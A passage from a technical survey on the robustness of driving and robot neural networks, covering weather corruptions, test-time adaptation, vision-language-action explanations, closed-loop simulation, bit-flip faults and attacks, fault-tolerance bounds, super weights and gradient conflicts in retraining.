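| VAD, clear | 0.72 m | 0.22% |
| VAD, darkness | 0.77 m | 0.45% |
| VAD, snow | 1.11 m | 0.89% |

(The clear-weather figures for UniAD differ from those of Fang and colleagues, so the two tables shouldn't be mixed.)

In darkness, VAD's path error grew by 5 centimetres and its collision rate doubled. A rate of 0.22 per cent is only about a dozen frames out of 5,689, so any one of these increases could be partly due to chance. Even a small increase can also multiply a rate that starts near zero. But both models had more collisions under all six corruptions, and in every case the collision rate grew by a larger factor than the path error.

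Averaging explains much of this. If snow changes one plan in 100, shifting it 1.5 metres sideways into a parked car, the average path error rises by at most 1.5 centimetres, too little to notice, but the collision rate rises by one percentage point.

A planner can also go wrong when its cameras are clean. Fang and colleagues trained the planner SparseDrive only on drives in Boston and tested it in Singapore. Its path error was 0.61 metres in Boston, but 1.06 metres in Singapore's One-North district and 1.08 metres in Queenstown. Although the two Singapore districts had almost the same path error, the collision rate was 0.45 per cent in One-North and 0.10 per cent in Queenstown, a difference that path error alone would not reveal.

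Language-based planners add another way for the average to mislead, since they sometimes return no usable path. Liao and colleagues built their own vision-language planner, RoboDriveVLM, and also tested it with corrupted text prompts. Under malicious text it produced invalid output in 2,916 of the 5,689 frames. Its average path error was still 0.40 metres, against 0.39 normally, because frames without a path drop out of the average. Liao and colleagues therefore multiply the relative error by one plus the share of invalid outputs:

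relative error = (average error when corrupted / average error when clean) × (1 + invalid / total)

For the malicious prompts, this gives about 151 per cent. That still seems lenient for a planner that returned nothing usable half the time, but it is better than 103 per cent. The harm from ordinary damage to the prompt was easier to see. When words were missing, the path error rose to 1.35 metres and the collision rate rose from 0.14 to 0.63 per cent.

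### Which perception errors change the plan

A van detected half a metre too far to the left may matter a great deal or not at all, depending on where the car is going. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) makes this precise for planners that choose between actions by *expected utility*. Such a planner has a function U(s, a) that measures how good action a is if the world is in state s. The planner doesn't know s exactly, so perception supplies a probability distribution q(s), and the planner picks the action with the highest average utility under q.

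Take two actions, a and b, and write ΔU(s) for U(s, a) − U(s, b). The planner prefers a to b if

ξ = ∫ q(s) ΔU(s) ds

is positive. If the correct distribution was p rather than q, the perception error changes this preference by

∫ (q(s) − p(s)) ΔU(s) ds

The error q − p therefore splits into two parts. The part along ΔU, the *planning-critical error*, shifts the preference between the two actions. The part at right angles to ΔU does not change the preference, so Li and Yang call it the *planning-invariant error*. The geometry is the same as in the sensitivity rule, with ΔU in place of g_k, but here it holds for errors of any size because an average is linear in the probabilities.

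In an example from Li and Yang, a car 2 metres wide drives down the middle of a road 6 metres wide. A traffic cone is 2 to 3 metres left of the centre, but perception places it 0 to 1 metre left. Driving on has a utility of −10 if the cone is within a metre of the centre and 0 otherwise. Braking hard has a utility of −5 wherever the cone is.

With correct perception, driving on leads by 0 − (−5) = 5. With the error it trails by 5, so the car brakes hard for a cone that wasn't in its way. To see how much of the error was critical, compare its projection on ΔU with its full size. ΔU is −5 across the middle 2 metres and +5 across the outer 4, so ∫ΔU² is 150. The squared error ∫(q − p)² is 2, and the change in preference is −10. The critical share is

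(−10)² / (150 × 2) = 1/3

Now suppose that perception had put the cone between 2 and 3 metres to the right instead. The error would be 5 metres rather than 2, but driving on would still lead by 5, so the whole error is planning-invariant.

A planning-critical error need not change the action. If the error cut the lead of driving on over the next-best action from 5 to 3, the car would still drive on, with less margin. Li and Yang also warn against judging an error by how far it moves the car, which is what path error measures. Detecting a cone that doesn't exist might cause a wide but harmless detour, while placing a real cone slightly out of position might cause a small detour that hits it.

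The method needs an explicit utility function, which a network trained to imitate human driving doesn't have, so ΔU can't be computed directly for UniAD. UniAD's bounding boxes are a poor substitute because the planner doesn't take them as input. The distinction is still useful for designing tests, since it shows why a detector's overall accuracy in snow doesn't measure how safely the car will drive.

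### Adapting the network on the road

*Test-time adaptation* aims to correct a network's features when conditions change, such as when snow starts, by adjusting some of its weights during operation without labelled data. Fang and colleagues designed a version for driving that adjusts only the scale and offset parameters in selected normalisation layers, which keep the values inside a network in a steady range. In UniAD, these are 30,208 of roughly 132 million parameters. The adjustment takes about 47 milliseconds per frame.

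Nobody on the road can tell the network where the van really is, so the method relies on two substitutes for a correct answer. One is confidence. For a detection score q, the entropy

−q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)

is highest at 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1, so lowering it undoes the flattening. But a network can become confident about something false, as Fang and colleagues point out. The other substitute is the car's own motion. The method takes an earlier frame, recomputes where the plan would have put the car by now, and compares that position with where the car actually is. The loss adds the squared distance to the entropy. Two safeguards limit the drift of the weights: the method clips each change to stay near a running average, and it discards any change that doesn't improve the agreement with the observed motion.

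Fang and colleagues report how much of the damage this repairs as

recovery = (corrupted − adapted) / (corrupted − clean)

In snow, adaptation cut ST-P3's path error from 7.69 to 6.54 metres and its collision rate from 6.58 to 3.43 per cent, reversing 26 and 63 per cent of the increases caused by snow. UniAD's path error fell from 1.18 to 1.13 metres and its collision rate from 0.97 to 0.84 per cent, reversing 21 and 19 per cent of the increases. Even after adaptation, UniAD's collision rate in snow was almost three times its rate on clear images.

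The two substitutes also help with different problems. In a test with camera noise instead of snow, giving UniAD only the motion signal removed 20 per cent of its path error but slightly raised its collision rate. Giving it only the confidence signal removed 19 per cent of the added collisions and almost none of the path error. Using both removed 30 per cent of the path error and 35 per cent of the added collisions.

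The motion signal is stronger in this test than it would be in a self-driving car. In nuScenes a human drove the car, so the observed position shows where a good driver went. A self-driving car follows its own plan, so if it executes a bad plan accurately, the observed motion will match that plan. The signal also needs accurate positioning. With 4 metres of GPS noise, 10 degrees of heading noise and motion blur, adaptation did not reduce UniAD's path error.

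### Stated reasons in fog and darkness

Some vision-language-action models output an explanation with each path, which might help show where a wrong plan came from. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested one of these models, Nvidia's Alpamayo R1, on 1,996 recorded scenes under eight disturbances. For each scene, the model gives a short explanation and 64 path points covering 6.4 seconds. The study counted an explanation as changed if even one word differed from the explanation for the clean image.

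| Disturbance | Path error | Changed explanations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 m | – |
| Light fog | 2.06 m | 16.9% |
| Darkness | 2.06 m | 39.0% |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 m | 33.8% |
| Strongest noise | 2.30 m | 52.7% |

Almost 99 per cent of the changed explanations involved a different action or a different object, so counting single words is less strict than it sounds. In one scene, the model's original explanation was that it aimed to keep its distance from the car ahead. With noise added, the explanation became that it could stay in lane because nothing needed its attention. The new explanation was worded just as confidently, but it left out the car ahead and therefore the reason to slow down.

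When the explanation changed, the path usually changed too. Priyadershi and Frtunikj report an average deviation between the clean and disturbed paths of 21.8 metres when the explanation changed and 4.1 metres when it didn't. Their formula appears to combine the distances at all 64 points into one length, which would make the typical shift about 2.7 and 0.5 metres per point. A shift of 21.8 metres per point would also be hard to reconcile with path errors of around 2 metres. On either reading, the deviation was about five times as large when the explanation changed.

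The link between the text and the path is a correlation. As Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge, both may depend on the same damaged features without either controlling the other. When they suppressed the model's explanations, its path error on clean images rose from 2.01 to 2.31 metres. This suggests the explanations help somewhat with planning the path, but suppressing them also cut the output to a single token, so the test didn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

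The worst-affected scenes were stopping at signals and following another vehicle. A car ahead is an excellent visual cue when the camera can pick it up, and vehicle-following had the lowest error of any scene type on clean images, at 1.75 metres. Under the strongest noise, that error rose by 0.34 metres.

None of six standard filters used to clean up the images gave a statistically significant improvement. Filtering reduced the deviation in badly affected scenes but increased it in mildly affected ones. Blurring had similarly mixed effects in the multi-task experiment by Sobh and colleagues, where it protected some heads and harmed others.

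A model's fluent explanations are more of a worry because its confidence doesn't always fall when its images get worse. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five vision-language models on questions about driving scenes, with and without glare, fog, motion blur and obstructions on the lens. On questions about objects in nuScenes scenes, glare cut the accuracy of the general-purpose model Qwen3.5-9B from 42.1 to 29.5 per cent and widened the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy from 49.5 to 63.4 points. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 92 per cent without glare and 93 per cent with it.

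On questions taken from French driving-theory tests, the same disturbances barely changed any model's accuracy. Those questions also require knowledge of driving, so some answers may not depend much on the image. A driving model could therefore look robust on this kind of test because the questions rarely require it to use the image.

### When the car follows the wrong plan

All the results so far come from recordings or still images, where a bad plan has no consequences. On the road, a heading error of one degree at 15 metres per second carries the car about 26 centimetres sideways every second. After three seconds, the car is some 80 centimetres off course and pointing towards the kerb. Training data from competent human driving contains few views like this, so the image may be out-of-distribution even if the snow has stopped and the lens is clear.

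Feedback can also correct errors. If snow hides a stopped car and the network brakes late, the car looks larger in the next frames, which makes it easier to detect. Only closed-loop tests can show whether errors grow or shrink in a given situation.

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) ran such tests in the CARLA driving simulator on two end-to-end networks, TransFuser and InterFuser. They disturbed only the camera images, not the lidar or other sensors. CARLA's *driving score* is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for a vehicle, and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42.

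| Blurred camera frames | TransFuser score | TransFuser's distance from lane centre | InterFuser score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.23 m | 74.2 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 0.22 m | 70.0 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 0.13 m | 26.1 |
| All | 0.13 | 1.47 m | 1.5 |

The simulation ran at 20 frames per second, so blurring every eleventh frame produced about two bad frames a second, which lowered TransFuser's score by 64 points. With every fourth frame blurred, TransFuser finished the route and kept closer to the lane centre than in its undisturbed run, but lost 82 points to infractions. This is the closed-loop counterpart of a low path error with many collisions, because the car can hold its lane very well while failing to react to what is in the lane.

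The results for two other disturbances, faint false objects and coloured stripes, were much less orderly. TransFuser scored 100 with strong stripes in every fourth frame but 21.6 with strong stripes in every eleventh. InterFuser scored 100 in three of the runs with stripes, compared with 74.2 in the undisturbed run, where it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the harm depends on whether a distortion happens to cover something important. They credit InterFuser's smaller losses to a safety controller that limits its actions. They tested only one route of 1,130 metres, so individual scores may depend heavily on luck.

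Fang and colleagues tested five other models on ten simulated routes with heavy camera noise. SparseDriveV2's driving score fell from 82.6 to 40.6, and it collided on eight routes instead of two. Adaptation raised the score to 45.3, but the model still collided on eight routes. Adaptation reduced the number of routes on which TransFuser++ collided from seven to four, compared with three without noise. The motion signal is therefore still somewhat useful when the car drives itself. These figures are favourable, though, because Fang and colleagues reported the best configuration wherever they had tried several.

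### Does joint training absorb upstream errors?

Researchers often recommend joint training as the remedy for errors that build up in modular pipelines. A jointly trained planner learns from features that already contain the encoder's mistakes, so it can learn how much weight to give those features.

Training fits the planner to feature errors at the rate they occur in the training data, so a planner trained on little snow will rely too heavily on snowy features. Suppose the gap to the car ahead varies around its average with a standard deviation of 10 metres, and a visual feature measures the difference from that average with a typical error of 2 metres. The planner multiplies the feature by a weight to estimate the difference. The best weight is 10²/(10² + 2²), or about 0.96, which leaves a typical error of about 2 metres. If snow raises the feature's error to 10 metres, a planner that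 still uses 0.96 will have a typical error of about 9.6 metres. The best weight for snow would be 0.5, which would reduce that error to about 7.1 metres.

UniAD's tolerance of missed objects and the small rise in its path error in snow offer some support for absorption, but its collision rate more than tripled. ST-P3 did much worse, but it is also an end-to-end network, so end-to-end training can't explain the difference between them.

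Liao and colleagues provide a harder test, although they didn't design it as one. RoboDriveVLM also takes in lidar and radar data, and they left the lidar data intact in the darkness test because lidar doesn't need daylight. If the planner had learned to discount a bad camera, it could have relied on the lidar. Instead, its path error rose from 0.39 to 0.57 metres and its collision rate from 0.14 to 0.25 per cent, which suggests that planners probably have to be designed to tolerate a lost sensor.

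A path may also stay steady because the planner relies little on its cameras. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024), Li and colleagues (a different group from Li and Yang) found that some open-loop scores depend mostly on the car's own speed and position, which planners often receive as an input called *ego status*. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour on a straight road will nearly always be about 14 metres further along in a second, and a planner can predict that without camera input. If it does, a steady path in snow isn't a sign of absorption, because the planner hardly used the features that the snow damaged.

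Several of the results above fit this explanation. OpenEMMA, a language-based planner that Liao and colleagues rebuilt for their comparison, takes in five seconds of the car's speed and curvature but only one front-camera image. Its path error was between 1.08 and 1.10 metres under all six corruptions, against 0.95 on clean images. Alpamayo's path stayed nearly steady in darkness while 39 per cent of the explanations changed, and Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that the car's recent motion kept the path steady. The same reliance on motion could also explain why CoIRL-AD's collision rate rose in snow while its path error stayed flat, since the car's speed and position contain no information about a pedestrian who has just stepped off the kerb.

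To settle the question, someone would have to train the same network twice, once jointly and once stage by stage, disturb both versions in the same way and let them drive. None of these experiments did that.

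## Faults in stored weights and activations

A fault in a car's computer can make it compute the wrong features even when the lenses are clean and the weather is clear. The fault can corrupt stored weights, which stay the same from frame to frame, or stored *activations*, the intermediate values that each layer computes for the current frame and passes to the next layer.

### How a stored number goes wrong

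Computers store numbers as bits, and a physical disturbance can flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) names cosmic radiation and low-voltage operation as causes, and *VAP* (Wan, Gan and colleagues, 2024) adds changes in temperature. Engineers call such a flip a *soft error* if the chip stays intact. An ageing or badly made memory cell can fail repeatedly. Attackers can also flip bits on purpose. In a *Rowhammer* attack, a program accesses some rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows change.

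Some faults crash or freeze the program, and Wan and colleagues consider these milder because the computer can restart the process. In *silent data corruption*, the program keeps running and returns a wrong result, such as a command to accelerate when the car should slow down. Many memories store extra check bits, which in the standard scheme can correct one flipped bit in a block of memory but can only detect, not correct, two.

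The size of the error depends on which bit flips and how the computer stores the number. A common way to save memory is to store weights as integers between −128 and 127 and multiply them by a scale. If the scale is 0.004 and the stored integer is 10, the weight is 0.040. Flipping the lowest bit gives 11, or 0.044, and flipping the sign bit gives −118, or −0.472. Floating-point formats allow far larger errors. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

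A corrupted value that large is easy to notice. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) flipped ten or more random bits in a robot network stored in bfloat16, and its outputs were no longer valid numbers. The corrupted weight of −0.472 is harder to catch because weights with the same scale can legitimately reach about ±0.5.

If the weight from neuron i to neuron j changes by δ, the weighted sum of inputs at neuron j changes by δ times the output of neuron i. The change has no effect on a frame where neuron i outputs zero. Many networks then replace every negative sum with zero, which also removes some errors, such as a shift from −3 to −2. An error that survives reaches the neurons of the next layer, multiplied by a different weight for each. The resulting error at the end of the encoder is the Δz of the sensitivity rule, and each head responds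 to it according to its own sensitivities.

Image encoders often apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so a bit flip in one weight can distort features across the whole image, frame after frame. An error in an activation usually disappears when the next frame overwrites it, unless the network carries information forward in time.

### How many neurons can a network lose?

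El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, worked out how many neurons a trained network can lose, without retraining, before its output becomes unacceptably wrong. They start with a single layer. Each neuron i outputs a value y_i between 0 and 1, and the network's output is the weighted sum w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … A *crashed* neuron outputs 0. The network tolerates N_fail crashed neurons, whichever ones they are, if

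N_fail ≤ (ε − ε′)/w_m

Here ε is the largest error the application can accept, ε′ is the largest error of the intact network, and w_m is the largest absolute value of any output weight. Losing neuron i changes the output by |w_i|y_i, which is at most w_m because y_i is at most 1. Losing N_fail neurons therefore adds at most N_fail × w_m to ε′, and the total must stay within ε.

If ε = 0.10, ε′ = 0.04 and w_m = 0.02, the network tolerates (0.10 − 0.04)/0.02 = 3 crashed neurons. A fourth could raise the error to 0.12.

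The tolerance comes from spare accuracy. If the intact network only just meets the required accuracy, ε′ equals ε and it can't tolerate losing any neuron that affects its output. Copying every neuron and halving the output weights leaves the output unchanged but lowers w_m to 0.01, so the network tolerates six crashes, which is the same share of its neurons as before because it now has twice as many.

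A neuron that sends a wrong value can do more harm than one that sends nothing. Researchers in distributed computing call such a component *Byzantine*. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui prove that if nothing limits the value, no network can tolerate even one Byzantine neuron, because a large enough value outweighs everything the other neurons contribute. If each faulty neuron's error is at most C, then N_fail × w_m × C must stay within the margin ε − ε′. With C = 5 in the example above, one Byzantine neuron could shift the output by 0.10, which exceeds the margin of 0.06, so the network tolerates none. An 8-bit integer keeps a flipped weight within a narrow range and bfloat16 doesn't, which is one reason the storage format matters.

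For a network with L layers, the worst-case error is

E = C × Σ_l [ f_l × K^(L−l) × m_(L+1) × Π_k (N_k − f_k) m_k ]

The sum covers layers l = 1 to L, and the product covers the layers k after l. Layer k has N_k neurons, of which f_k are faulty, and m_k is the largest weight on its inputs (m_(L+1) belongs to the output). K is the steepest slope of the *activation function*, which turns a neuron's sum into its output. The network tolerates the faults if E is below ε − ε′. For crashed neurons with outputs between 0 and 1, C is 1. At worst, a faulty weight has the same effect as a faulty neuron with an error of C × K.

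### Why the bound becomes loose

Each later layer multiplies the worst-case error by roughly K × N × m, where K is the maximum slope of the activation function, N is the number of neurons in the layer and m is the largest weight. For layers of 100 neurons with a largest weight of 0.1 and a standard sigmoid activation function, for which K is 1/4, the factor is 2.5 per layer. A single neuron crash six layers before the last therefore gives a bound of 2.5⁶ × 0.1, or about 24. This bound is correct but useless, because the last layer's 100 outputs lie between 0 and 1 and have weights of at most 0.1, so no earlier fault can change the final output by more than 10.

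The worst-case bound on output error is pessimistic because it assumes that every error is multiplied by the largest weight, meets every activation function at its steepest point and adds to all the others. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) describes the bound as tight for a network with the fewest possible neurons, but modern driving networks have far more neurons than that minimum.

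Testing every combination of failed neurons is impractical. In *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017) imagine a satellite chip with 150 neurons that may lose 50 to radiation. There are about 2 × 10⁴⁰ ways to choose the 50, and engineers would need to test each one on every possible input.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume that neurons crash at random, each with a small probability p, and estimate the average error and its spread. Suppose 1,000 input neurons all have the value 1 and p is 0.001. At one extreme, the output is the average of all the neurons. About one neuron crashes, and the output falls to roughly 0.999. At the other extreme, the output copies a single neuron, so it is exactly right 999 times in 1,000 and falls to zero otherwise. The average loss is the same in both networks, but only the second can fail completely after one fault.

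This approach gives useful guarantees for wide layers in which neighbouring neurons compute similar things. It also assumes that neurons fail independently, as they might on neuromorphic chips, where every neuron is a physical component. An ordinary processor runs many neurons on the same circuits, so one defect in a car's computer could affect many of them at once.

### Three flips in a robot's network

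Gao and colleagues found that random and worst-case damage to vision-language-action models can have very different effects. They stored the weights as 8-bit integers and flipped bits, either at random or chosen for the harm they would do. They then tested the models on LIBERO, a set of closed-loop simulated tasks for a robot arm.

| Model and task set | No flips | Chosen flips | Random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
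| OpenVLA, Spatial | 88% | 0% with 3 flips | 80% with 300 flips |
| OpenVLA, Long | 50% | 0% with 1 flip | – |
| π0, Object | 86.7% | 3.3% with 100 flips | 70% with 100 flips |
| π0.5, Spatial | 93.3% | 0% with 300 flips | 96.7% with 300 flips |

The percentages are task success rates over 30 to 50 attempts. OpenVLA's success on the Spatial tasks averaged 90 per cent across five random draws of 300 flips, so the 80 per cent in the table probably doesn't reflect real damage. The drop for π0 under random flips, from 26 successes in 30 to 21, could also be chance.

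Gao and colleagues attribute the collapse after three flips to small errors that build up over about 200 steps. The average error per step was 0.105, which they call modest, but it was more than half the usual size of that model's actions (0.169). Feedback may still have made the errors worse. The longest tasks failed after a single flip, as this explanation would predict, though the intact robot completed only half of them.

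OpenVLA's action head picks each number in an action from 256 fixed values, and a variant's head outputs the numbers directly. Both models collapsed after one to five chosen bit flips. The heads of π0 and π0.5 use *flow matching*, which refines random noise into an action over several steps. These models collapsed after about 100 to 300 flips.

Repeated refinement may dampen errors, but Gao and colleagues didn't isolate the cause. Their numbers also depend on how well they chose which bits to flip. Their main method needed about 100 flips to reduce π0's success rate to zero, while an alternative needed about 1,000, so a better method might need fewer than 100.

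A fault in weights that serve several outputs can also disrupt one output and leave the others nearly unchanged, which is consistent with the sensitivity rule. In a test on recorded frames, three bit flips chosen to disturb the gripper reversed its command on 99 per cent of steps but barely changed the arm's motion.

Gao and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that had to put a block in a bowl. It succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts with the intact network, 16 of 20 after 100 random bit flips in the weights, and none of 20 after 100 chosen flips. The team made the flips in software, so the trial doesn't show that an attacker could make them through the hardware. They also assume memory without effective error correction. They consider one to five flips comparable to what published Rowhammer attacks have achieved, but they don't claim this for 100 to 300.

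### Protecting a small share of the weights

If harmful flips are concentrated in a few places, a developer could protect only those places. Gao and colleagues tested this by assuming that some weights could not be corrupted and reselecting the most harmful flips from the rest. In a model without flow matching, which succeeded 90 per cent of the time when intact, protecting one early layer (3.1 per cent of the weights) kept success at 80 per cent after three flips and 60 per cent after 100. Protecting a random 3.0 per cent of the weights left success at only 10 per cent after three flips.

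Protecting the part that outputs the action did not help in a test on recorded frames. The most harmful bit flips were then in the early layer, and three were still enough to cause failure. Selective protection didn't help π0 either. Even after 14 per cent of its action-generating part was protected, the most harmful flips were elsewhere.

Checking everything is more dependable but takes more memory. For a model with 7 billion 8-bit weights, Gao and colleagues estimate that one check byte for every eight bytes would take about 0.9 gigabytes. The checks would also take time to run. This overhead seems practical for a car, but perhaps less so for a small robot.

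Protection is easier to target in a modular pipeline. Wan and colleagues injected single-cycle faults into the processors running Autoware, an open-source driving system, and measured how often each fault changed the final output. The perception stage often masked faults because it processes large amounts of overlapping data and smooths out odd values. Control nodes handle only a few numbers, and one control node passed on 80.2 per cent of faults.

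Wan and colleagues gave perception a light software check and ran planning and control on duplicate hardware. The share of faults that reached the output fell from 46.5 per cent to zero. Energy use rose by about 4 per cent, compared with 170 per cent for running the entire system in triplicate. The zero figure covers only the faults they injected, and they assumed that the memory already had error correction. The result doesn't show that perception would mask a flipped weight, which stays wrong for many frames.

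The low-overhead part of this scheme requires a separate control node to duplicate. An end-to-end network has none, so engineers must either find the critical weights or duplicate the whole computation. Wan and colleagues report that Tesla's self-driving chip already duplicates its processing logic, with one copy as a backup.

### Two weights among seven billion

Even without an attacker, a network can depend heavily on very few weights. Researchers call these *super weights*, and the evidence for them comes from language models. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated an earlier experiment by setting such weights to zero and measuring *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 10 is roughly like choosing among ten equally likely next words.

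| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → unbounded | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → unbounded | 80.8% → 25.1% |

Accuracy is the score on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions on which guessing gives about 25 per cent. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold, yet it still answered most questions correctly, because choosing the likeliest of four given answers is much easier than predicting text. The multiple-choice test alone would have shown only a moderate loss, although the model could no longer predict text.

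These weights were important across different texts. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weight positions produced the largest activation spikes for all 1,000 text samples that Subramanian and colleagues tried. Of the two extreme networks above, parts of these models seem closer to the one that copies a single neuron than to the one that averages.

Zeroing two weights had no effect in five other models, but this probably doesn't mean that those models lack super weights. The team may well have missed the weights that mattered, because it picked the largest ones in these models. In the five models that collapsed, it used positions that the original study had located through activation spikes. Size is evidently a poor guide, since the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which was unharmed, were bigger than OLMo-1B's. Llama-3.1-8B was also unharmed, although it is a close successor to Llama-3-8B, which collapsed.

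A single random fault is very unlikely to hit either of two critical weights among 7 billion. Setting a weight to zero also differs from flipping one of its bits, which might change it only slightly. Subramanian and colleagues did not test robot or driving networks, but many vision-language-action models are built from language models of this kind and could also depend on a few critical weights.

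### Two bits in a driver-assistance network

Zhao and colleagues' study of openpilot comes closest to examining a fault in a car's shared features. Openpilot is an open-source system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Its network, Supercombo, has an encoder and several heads that estimate the lane, the car ahead and a path. Separate planners use these outputs.

Researchers ran openpilot in the CARLA simulator, flipped two bits in the weights of its driving network, Supercombo, and let the car keep driving. They chose double flips because standard error correction can't repair them. It can usually detect them, though, so a real system might raise an alarm or stop using the network.

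| Flipped bits | Too close to car ahead | Left its lane | Forward collision | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Two random bits | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Two chosen bits, random moment | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
| Two chosen bits, dangerous moment | 42.3% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

Random flips made almost no difference, though the 400 runs covered very few of the more than 53 billion possible pairs. Chosen flips at a dangerous moment, such as when the car was approaching another, led to a collision in 85.5 per cent of runs. The comparison somewhat favours the chosen flips because they included exponent bits as well as sign bits, while the random method flipped only sign bits. Flipping an exponent bit can change a 32-bit floating-point weight enormously.

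The results for each type of fault show that a common cause can produce two hazards in the same run. Flips chosen only to make the car accelerate brought it too close to the car ahead in 60 per cent of runs, but also made it leave its lane in 32.5 per cent. Flips chosen to steer it left made it leave its lane in 85 per cent of runs and come too close in about 34 per cent. Because the two steering figures add up to more than 100 per cent, both hazards must have occurred in at least 18 per cent of the steering runs.

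Shared features could explain the overlap. So could the car's motion, because a speeding car is more likely to run wide on a bend, and a car that swerves may end up close to another vehicle, even if the fault damages only one output. The study doesn't report how much each head's output changed, which readers would need to know to tell these explanations apart. Zhao and colleagues say that faults delayed or suppressed openpilot's hazard warnings, but they don't give a rate.

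The weakness also appears in openpilot 0.10.3, which has a redesigned network and 16-bit weights. Chosen bit flips caused forward collisions in 27.5 per cent of runs across two scenarios and lane departures in 50 per cent. Neither occurred without the flips.

Older tests on modular systems also found that random faults are rarely dangerous. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports injecting 800 faults into the graphics processor in each of three scenarios. About 7 per cent crashed or froze the software, but silent corruption never led to a safety breach. The hardware test bench in *FaultGene* (2026) still uses this kind of test. It flips bits in processor registers, which hold values during a calculation, and lets the errors spread through the driving software.

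### When later layers compensate

Some networks can partly compensate for a disabled layer. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this in language models answering factual questions. The experiment disabled one attention layer, which moves information between words, by replacing its output with output from a different prompt. A later attention layer then contributed more to the correct answer and made up for part of the loss.

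Another kind of layer, the MLP layer, processes each word's vector separately. Near the end of the network, some MLP layers normally lower the score of the likeliest next word, which gives the network a second way to compensate. Suppose one attention layer adds 2.0 to the correct word's score, another adds 0.5, and a late MLP layer subtracts 1.0, for a total of 1.5. Without the first layer, the total would be −0.5. If the second layer now adds 1.3 and the MLP layer subtracts only 0.4, the total is 0.9. The network has lost 0.6, although the disabled layer was contributing 2.0. (The numbers are made up.)

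The effect appeared even in models trained without *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that others learn to fill in. Spare capacity of the kind El Mhamdi and Guerraoui describe could explain how a network can compensate, but not why training produces layers that do so.

Self-repair makes faults harder to study, because disabling a layer and measuring the change in output underestimates what the layer normally does. It could also hide a fault while the system is running. If a driving network lost one layer and another took over, the planned path might barely change, but a second fault in the replacement layer could then do much more harm than it would alone.

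The super-weight results show that compensation has limits, since later layers didn't make up for the loss of two weights in OLMo-7B. *The Hydra Effect* also found that disabling a layer affected only a few of the layers after it, so most of the network doesn't help compensate. How much of this applies to a driving encoder is unknown. In a design like UniAD's, though, any compensation inside one head would leave the shared grid damaged for the other heads.

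## When retraining one ability changes others

Developers usually retrain a network to fix one behaviour, but retraining changes millions of weights. Suppose a car brakes too late for cyclists, so its developers train the network further on scenes with cyclists. This adjusts the encoder as well as the planner, so the features for every other scene change too.

### The effect of one training step

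For a task A, the gradient g_A lists how fast A's loss rises as each shared weight increases. A training step moves the weights the opposite way:

θ_new = θ − η g_A

Here η sets the size of the step. With the new weights, the encoder computes slightly different features even for a frame without a cyclist, and each head responds according to its own sensitivities. The loss of another task, B, changes by about

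ΔL_B ≈ −η g_A · g_B = −η |g_A| |g_B| cos φ

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. If the angle is more than 90 degrees, the cosine is negative and the step for A raises B's loss. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) calls such gradients *conflicting*.

For example, suppose two shared weights have gradients g_A = (3, 1) and g_B = (−2, 1), with η = 0.01. The step lowers A's loss by 0.10 but raises B's by 0.05, because g_A · g_B is −5. The paper's remedy, PCGrad, removes the part of g_A that lies along g_B, leaving (1, 2), which is at right angles to g_B. A step using this gradient doesn't change B's loss, to first order, but it lowers A's by only 0.05. The method also needs B's gradient, so it can't protect an ability that the developers forgot to include in training.

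Conflict is hard to avoid in a network that has finished training. Suppose the developers have trained it until the weighted sum λ_A L_A + λ_B L_B can't fall any further. The gradient of the sum is then zero, so

λ_A g_A = −λ_B g_B

Unless both gradients are zero, they point in exactly opposite directions, so any further step for A alone harms B. The rule is only approximate because real training stops short of this point and new cyclist scenes change A's loss.

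Driving networks show signs of such conflicts. *Divide and Merge* (2025) reports that end-to-end training typically worsens object and map perception, and that learning motion separately from the identity of objects removes this negative transfer. *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training* (2026) trains separate parameters for perception and planning in the driving network HiP-AD, then merges them into one model, and reports better results in open-loop and closed-loop tests. PCGrad may not be enough by itself, since *Recon* (2023) found that methods like it reduced the number of conflicts only slightly and sometimes increased it. *Recon* therefore gives each task its own copy of the parameters that conflict most.

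### Changing anything changes everything

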